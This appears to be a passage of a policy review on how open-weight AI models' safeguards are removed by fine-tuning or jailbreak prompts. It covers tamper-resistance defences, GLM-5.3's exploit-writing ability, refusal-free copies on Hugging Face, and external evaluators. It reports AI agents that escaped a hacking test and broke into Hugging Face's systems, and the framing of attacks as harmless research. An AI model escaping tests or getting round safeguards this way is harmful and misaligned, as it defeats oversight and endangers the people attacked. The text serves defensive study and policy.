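where U measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and R how far the defended model has lost its ability with harmless text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. The second term is necessary because filling the weights with random numbers would make a model perfectly tamper-resistant.

Much depends on the choice of U. The team had more success training the model to remain as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text, even after an attack, than training it to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible. Maximizing uncertainty eventually worked for the whole length of the simulated attack. Models trained to disrupt the attacker's training learned to spoil the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

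In the team's own tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the version with TAR averaged 35.2%, while versions with four other methods averaged 61.3% to 66.0%. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

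Che and colleagues confirmed that TAR resisted most of their fine-tuning, but they called the models' robustness "unremarkable" because the models often struggled to write fluently. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported weaker results against some attacks unlike those used in training. This is a problem for any defence of this kind because attackers can choose a method that the developer did not simulate. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that two defences designed to resist fine-tuning were weak against simpler attacks.

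Developers of defences also tend to overrate them. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by other people, the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

TAR and unlearning are meant to suppress something a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning the material at all. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

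The team filtered the text in two stages. A quick search for specialist terms let more than 90% of documents through without further checks. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The team also tried a stricter version that removed everything the first stage caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

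The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text did not give them the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the best post-training defences. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, rather than remove a safeguard to recover knowledge the model already has.

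Even so, 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training material could be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, according to their creators, and truly hazardous material may be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

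The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if that information is supplied in the prompt. The team gave the filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. A second defence, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

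It is hard to judge how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage for the model could also read it without the model. But experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and a model with real knowledge of a subject may have the same advantage over one without it. If so, filtering would still make the model less useful to an attacker. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

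Filtering is also unsuitable for many kinds of harm. Models need precise facts to help with a biological weapon, and those facts come from a small share of documents. Insulting people or helping with fraud takes no special knowledge, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse in experiments. Hacking is a difficult case because much of the same knowledge helps people defend computers.

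The method is also less dependable than the study's main result suggests. OpenAI's filtering had little visible effect on gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues worked with small models that had no chat training and knew less than comparable public ones. A larger model might infer more from the documents that remain. A developer also has to filter before pretraining, so the method can't repair a model that is already trained.

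### The case for and against publishing removal code

In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (2025), FAR.AI's researchers say they want their toolkit to show how fragile current safeguards are, give developers and regulators a consistent way to measure that fragility, and encourage work on better safeguards. Their precedent is AutoAttack (2020), a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, which they credit with speeding up research on defences.

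Defences for language models also needed a common test. According to Hossain and colleagues, earlier studies used different attacks, data and measures, so nobody could tell which defence was best. TamperBench showed that several defences with promising published results did almost nothing against a thorough attacker, and that others damaged the model. A developer who relied on the original papers might have released a dangerous model, believing its safeguards would last.

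Unlike an attack on an image classifier, which produces an altered picture that fools it, removing a language model's safeguards gives the attacker a working model that will answer harmful requests indefinitely. The attacker can also give copies of that model to others.

The code adds little, though, for most people who might misuse the toolkits today. The removal methods came from published research, so skilled people could already use them, and the toolkits mainly save them time. Unskilled people can download one of the thousands of models that others have already modified. The Safety Gap Toolkit, as published in 2025, also could not retrain the largest models. Even with eight of the leading AI processors of the time, FAR.AI had to write separate code to retrain the Llama model with 405 billion weights.

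Publishing TamperBench's code most helps people who can run a program but lack the skill to adapt an attack to a new model, because its automatic search does that for them. This help matters little as long as modified copies of each new model soon appear anyway. The best objection to publishing the code is that the help would matter much more if tamper resistance improved.

TamperBench's maintainers invite other researchers to contribute new attacks. One of these might defeat the safeguards of a model that was released because it had passed every available test, while leaving its dangerous abilities in biology intact. In ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw can give the company time to fix it before publishing, but a model's developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can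 at most make removal laborious. A public program that automates the work removes some of that protection.

Secrecy would not stop a well-funded attacker, who could probably find the same weakness, and other developers could unknowingly copy a defence that doesn't work. The objection is a poor reason to withdraw the existing toolkits, whose methods were already public. But it does justify treating a new attack differently if it breaks a safeguard that a dangerous released model depends on. The researchers could publish how far the attack succeeded and share the code only with developers and vetted testers. This would make the result harder for other researchers to check, but it has been done before. The UK AI Security Institute let Che and colleagues report how well its secret attack worked without publishing the attack.

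The toolkits are most useful if developers run them before releasing a model, when they can still change the safeguards or keep the weights private. A good result does not prove that a model is safe. Casper and colleagues reviewed the Safety Gap Toolkit and an earlier version of TamperBench and found that neither covered the full range of ways to change a model. Hossain and colleagues have since added attacks and the automatic search, but they have tested only refusals, mostly in models with at most 8 billion weights.

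## GLM-5.3 and the spread of models without safeguards

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai published the weights later that month, and within days other people had posted versions that don't refuse requests. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts. That was almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release publicly.

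Capable models without safeguards are now easy to get, but it is hard to say how much harm people have done with them. Open weights have also helped defenders. In July, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in after American commercial models refused to help.

### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a product of fine-tuning. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which the company published in June, and all of the improvement comes from further training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an analysis from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai had the model attempt a large and varied set of tasks in simulated workspaces and rewarded it for succeeding. In some of the tasks, Z.ai rewarded it for finding security flaws.

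GLM-5.3 improved most at hacking, which Z.ai had not been aiming for. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code, its score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack (an exploit), it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

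When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be better at hacking in 2025, its scores barely changed. Z.ai's result suggests that this finding may not hold for stronger models. GLM-5.2's weights were already public in June, so another company with Z.ai's skills and computing power could have trained them in the same way. Few attackers have those resources, but developers cannot assume that a model's abilities will stay at the level they measured before release.

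### What the two-week delay could achieve

At first Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company planned to use the two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai wanted these protections not to interfere with legitimate work, such as fixing bugs and authorised security testing.

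Trained refusals are the only safeguard that stays with a downloaded copy. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people would modify or use the model once the weights were public. The model card gives scores for coding, hacking and general ability but none for safety, so readers cannot use it to judge what the two weeks of work achieved.

The delay could still give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. But two weeks is little time to fix them. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview for months without a public release, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

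Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, with the last stage already scheduled. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, with no end date for the requirement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on August 17 by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Z.ai, so tests by people without a product to sell are especially useful.

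### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's hacking ability and its safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

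*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so this test does not show that either model is better. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6%, and GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 at none.

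An attacker can try repeatedly, which can raise the chance of success above the 12% rate per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit 73% of the time. The real figure depends on how the successes are spread across the flaws. With ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, 50 successes could mean that the model exploits five flaws every time and the others never, or that it exploits each one occasionally.

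These flaws all have patches, so the exploits would work only against people who had not updated their browsers. In a separate session, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This single demonstration shows that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws as well as exploit known ones, but not how often it would succeed.

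To test the safeguards, the researchers asked GLM-5.3 to attack critical systems in a simulated world. The model refused direct requests. They then tried three simple ways around the refusals, 50 times each, and the model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. The 100% was for a version whose weights the researchers had changed to remove refusals. On broader sets of clearly harmful requests, that version still refused between 2% and 12%, down from more than 90% before the change, and it performed no worse on science questions.

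Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk's account shows that this result mostly reflects a difference in access, because two of the three methods can't be used on Claude through Anthropic's API. Only the remaining method, which succeeded 64% of the time on GLM-5.3, tested how well each model's safeguards resisted the same request.

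Fasano and colleagues also say that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". This is somewhat overstated, since the released model refused most openly harmful requests, but its safeguards would do little to stop someone determined to misuse it. As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor and Anthropic does not publish its own weights.

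### Independent tests of Chinese open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested GLM-5.3. According to Vonk, CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" on September 17, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. This is compatible with Anthropic's seemingly more alarming result, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model that was already five months old.

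CAISI had assessed the previous model in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the company published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

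All these testers used ExploitBench, but they scored it differently. One measure gives partial credit for each step towards full control of the target, while the other counts only exploits that achieve full control.

| Tester, 2026 | Measure | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | Partial credit | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Complete exploits | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 flaws | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
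| Z.ai, August | Partial credit | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Two leading models: 78.0% and 76.5% |
| CAISI, September | Partial credit, best of three attempts | GLM-5.3: 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| Anthropic, September | Complete exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |

CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview was 57.2%, between the two partial-credit scores for GLM-5.3. The testers used different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Anthropic's finding that the two models are about equally good at this task.

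UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

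The institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had left a path open. Success there does not show that the model could break into a well-run company.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure to build a single complete exploit as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". That was a reasonable reading of the July test, but it does not apply to GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits in Anthropic's tests two months later. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the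 best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though the leading closed models did better. Models are improving too quickly for one model's limits to be reassuring for long. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5.

### When refusals do not stop hacking

These models often help with hacking even when their refusals haven't been removed, so removing them makes less difference than it might seem. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It usually still refused when given publicly known prompts meant to get around refusals, and those prompts tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the UK-US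 tests either.

A skilled attacker can therefore use an ordinary copy of such a model for much of the work, as long as the requests look like normal security research. A modified copy spares that attacker the occasional refusal, but it is more useful to someone who doesn't know how to divide an attack into innocent-looking parts and asks for the whole thing.

Refusals may matter more in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. A version without refusals could also answer the questions that GLM-5.2 refused. CAISI did not test such a version, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI also did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the test does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

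### Modified models on Hugging Face

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November. If the number had not changed since July, these models would have made up about one in 500 of the site's roughly 3.27 million public model repositories in late November.

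The count alone is a poor measure of danger. It depends on tags that uploaders choose, so it misses modified models without such a tag and can include several copies of the same one. A small model without refusals may be no more useful to a criminal than a search engine. But capable models are available too. Stokel-Walker found modified versions of GLM-5.3, and one of Kimi K3.1 that its creator advertised as unrestricted.

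Hugging Face's content policy, as Stokel-Walker describes it, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will do some of these things on request, but its creator may not have designed it for them. Hugging Face therefore has to decide when an unrestricted model counts as one designed for attacks.

Hugging Face's actions so far are hard to explain by any consistent rule. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for offensive hacking. In November the same creator still had other modified models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. The creator claimed this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders also continued to advertise models for offensive use, and the makers of one said they had tested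 it by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model but not the others.

If Hugging Face enforced the rule only against models advertised for attacks, uploaders could comply by changing the description. A rule based on testing would be harder to evade, but most people test security models on the same tasks whether they mean to attack or defend. Banning every model without refusals would be simpler but would also remove the ones researchers use.

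Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes the best case for stricter hosting rules. He accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but says that offering the finished models to everyone is different. Ready-made copies are most helpful to people who could not modify a model themselves. To use the largest models, however, those people would also need somewhere to run them. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker would probably have to rent. Stricter hosting rules would therefore matter most for models that are small enough to run at home but capable enough to be dangerous.

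### Availability and documented harm

Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers of these models "aren't hypothetical" and cites Anthropic's September tests as support. Those tests show what GLM-5.3 can do in a laboratory, but not that anyone has used a modified copy in a real attack.

GLM-5.2 drew similar warnings. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that advanced hacking skill was becoming much cheaper and easier to get. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals could use privately run models at this level to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. Both forecasts are plausible, and Anthropic has documented criminals using its own hosted models in a similar way, but neither forecast should count as a case of harm.

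Three incidents from 2026 are easy to mistake for attacks with modified open-weight models:

- In July AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. They were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, and they ran on OpenAI's models.
- In August researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, and open-source agents can run on many different models. Axios' account of the attack does not identify the model or say whether anyone had removed its safeguards.
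- In November a scan of Hugging Face's public models found five that contained malicious software or hidden instructions. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

The last case involves real danger, but to the people who download the models. Several of the five had names suggesting they were uncensored, so whoever uploaded them may have been exploiting the demand for models without refusals. Downloads are not the same as victims, despite the headline, since one person can download a file several times and many people never run it. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on another site that day.

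Attacks with modified models would also be hard to identify, because attackers can run the models privately and the resulting code may not show which model wrote it. Victims may find out how someone broke in without learning whether a model helped, let alone whether its refusals had been removed. A small number of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare. Likewise, a rise in AI-assisted attacks could not be attributed to these models without evidence of which models the attackers used.

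### The defenders' case

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best argument for open weights in security work. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* that the company confirmed an AI agent had powered the attack. When its staff tried to investigate with American commercial models, safeguards stopped the models from helping, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

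The refusals are understandable, because investigating an attack means asking about malicious code and how it works, much as an attacker would. But a safeguard that blocks the victim during an emergency does harm. Vetted access can reduce that harm for organisations that have already registered, though it helps less if a company discovers only after a break-in that it needs access. A model on the company's own computers also keeps confidential records private.

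Hugging Face was able to do this work with GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it. The case is therefore better evidence for publishing capable models, and for designing refusals that respond to malicious intent instead of technical subject matter, than for removing refusals altogether. It is also consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped with technical ones. That behaviour made the model useful to Hugging Face, but it would also let an attacker with a good cover story use it.

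Z.ai argues that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools, not just the organisations that closed-model companies select. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a potentially cheaper way for companies to find hidden flaws in their own systems. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that its abilities can benefit defenders. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix, while an attacker can exploit it immediately.

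People who build and study modified models disagree about removing safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, calls the resulting model "an answering machine" and regards the safety training that the tool removes as censorship. According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He may be right, but download counts cannot confirm this because they do not record how people use a model. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models are effective tools for professionals investigating flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, especially because creators lose control of a model once they release it.

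Andrew Arditi, who co-wrote a 2024 study that traced refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity, told Transformer he felt "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, in which users could customise a model without removing all of its safeguards. A defender could then turn off refusals about malicious code but keep those about biological weapons. This would have helped Hugging Face's investigators if an American company had offered it. In an open-weight model, the remaining safeguards would work only if users wanted to keep them.

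## EU rules and company programmes for outside evaluators

Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and test it however they like. The developer of a closed model decides who can do more than send it queries, unless a law requires it to give others access. An EU code of practice calls for independent evaluators to test the most advanced models, but developers can choose not to sign it, and signatories can claim exemptions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside groups work inside their companies. These evaluators see far more than a customer could, but the companies choose them and can withhold some of their evidence from the public.

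Neither the EU rules nor the company programmes offer much to researchers who haven't been invited. As OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, these researchers have to do more of their work on open-weight models.

### Why queries are not enough

No tester can try every request, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several other limits of testing by queries alone. An auditor cannot tell from queries which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot declines a harmful request, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked the answer, and only the model's own refusal would remain if someone stole the weights. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

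One of their examples is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with them about politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for flattery in its answers. An auditor who can also see the model's internal activity can check whether it contains any trace of the user's politics. If a classifier finds no trace, that is much stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model does not flatter users in this way.

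Fine-tuning lets an auditor search for abilities that the developer has trained the model not to show. Casper and colleagues argue that these dormant abilities matter if the weights leak, or if the developer publishes them or sells fine-tuning. Later tests of unlearning by Che and colleagues support this argument.

Evaluators can get some of the same evidence with less work from a helpful-only model, but they have to fine-tune a model to learn how easily a customer could remove its refusals or how training on new data would change it.

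Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. This access also helps auditors fine-tune the model, since developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work, and an auditor without those settings would have to find them from scratch.

Companies' main objection to deeper access is that their secrets or weights might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest safeguards borrowed from other fields. An auditor could run any test on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights, and they cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as a limited example. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial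 auditing. Developers regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors, so a company's own staff may be more likely than an auditor to pass on what they know.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least include queries, because they produce evidence about the system people actually use, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since queries are the right way to test how a product treats its users but reveal little about what someone could modify the model to do.

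### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these providers on August 2, 2026. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the duties are therefore enforceable for newer models.

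The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission says the number of such providers is small. The chapter's chairs describe the code as voluntary in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit. A provider that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

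Companies that sign must have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The company must give them adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, the versions with the fewest safety measures, and gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a given answer more likely. This is much more than being able to query the model, and it roughly matches the access Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024.

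A company does not need outside evaluators if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified ones and failed, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The comparison between models is based partly on benchmark results, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Both exemptions could be broad in practice. Benchmarks usually test a model as released, which can miss abilities that fine-tuning would reveal, as it did in gpt-oss. The other exemption could be broad because few organisations can do this work, and companies often use the same ones. METR and SecureBio, for example, have each reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that offers unattractive terms may also find it easier to say truthfully that it could find no evaluator.

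### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider

The code applies to companies that build models, and the Commission's guidelines also cover people who modify them. According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the Commission assumes this has happened if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

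Removing a model's safeguards takes nowhere near that much. Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and token, so the total is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

and the threshold is a third of that, 1.2 × 10²⁵. Now suppose someone fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens. This is a generous allowance, since ten examples can be enough. The fine-tuning takes

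6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is one 500,000th of the threshold. To reach it, this person would have to train the model on five trillion tokens.

People who fine-tune a model often don't know how much computation went into the original. If they cannot estimate it, the fine-tuning threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The fine-tuning in the example would still use only about 1/140,000 of that amount.

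The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating fine-tuners as providers. Its *General FAQ* says that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and that the Commission limits the duties of those who do. This spares a university group that makes a model safer, or a company that trains one to answer customers' questions, from paperwork designed for the largest developers.

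Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Removing a highly capable model's refusals takes almost no computation but may considerably increase its systemic risk, which is one of the changes the guidelines are supposed to cover. A lower threshold would not solve this, because one low enough to catch safeguard removal would also catch nearly all harmless fine-tuning, and the people who anonymously upload modified models would be the least likely to comply. A rule based on the modification's purpose or the model's later behaviour would fit the risk better but would be harder to enforce. For now, the original developer is the one who can be held to account.

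### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies let outsiders test unreleased models before 2026, but on strict terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that testers signed nondisclosure agreements and got helpful-only models when the tests required them. The contracts required OpenAI's written approval before publication and treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it both a "railfree" version and the final version, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR made no changes it considered problematic, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

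Pressure for closer inspection grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught such incidents, because these arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

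The table compares four arrangements. The details for METR come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The details for the two groups at OpenAI come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

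| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can use | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing contracts, 2025 | Organisations OpenAI invites | Early versions of models; helpful-only versions if the test needs them | Only what OpenAI approves in writing |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR staff | Company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Its own findings, without information in a few categories set in advance |
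| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six Apollo staff, for four months | Selected models, versions saved during training, data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, December 2026 | Transluce staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal model; selected alignment tests and past transcripts | Its own report, without confidential information or results from internal-only models |

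Anthropic's terms are more generous. It encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, and it has given up the right to veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

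OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme includes METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and will choose its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to an audit, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

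Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

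The limits on conversation matter because employees can tell an investigator where to look. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which warns readers but doesn't give them the information.

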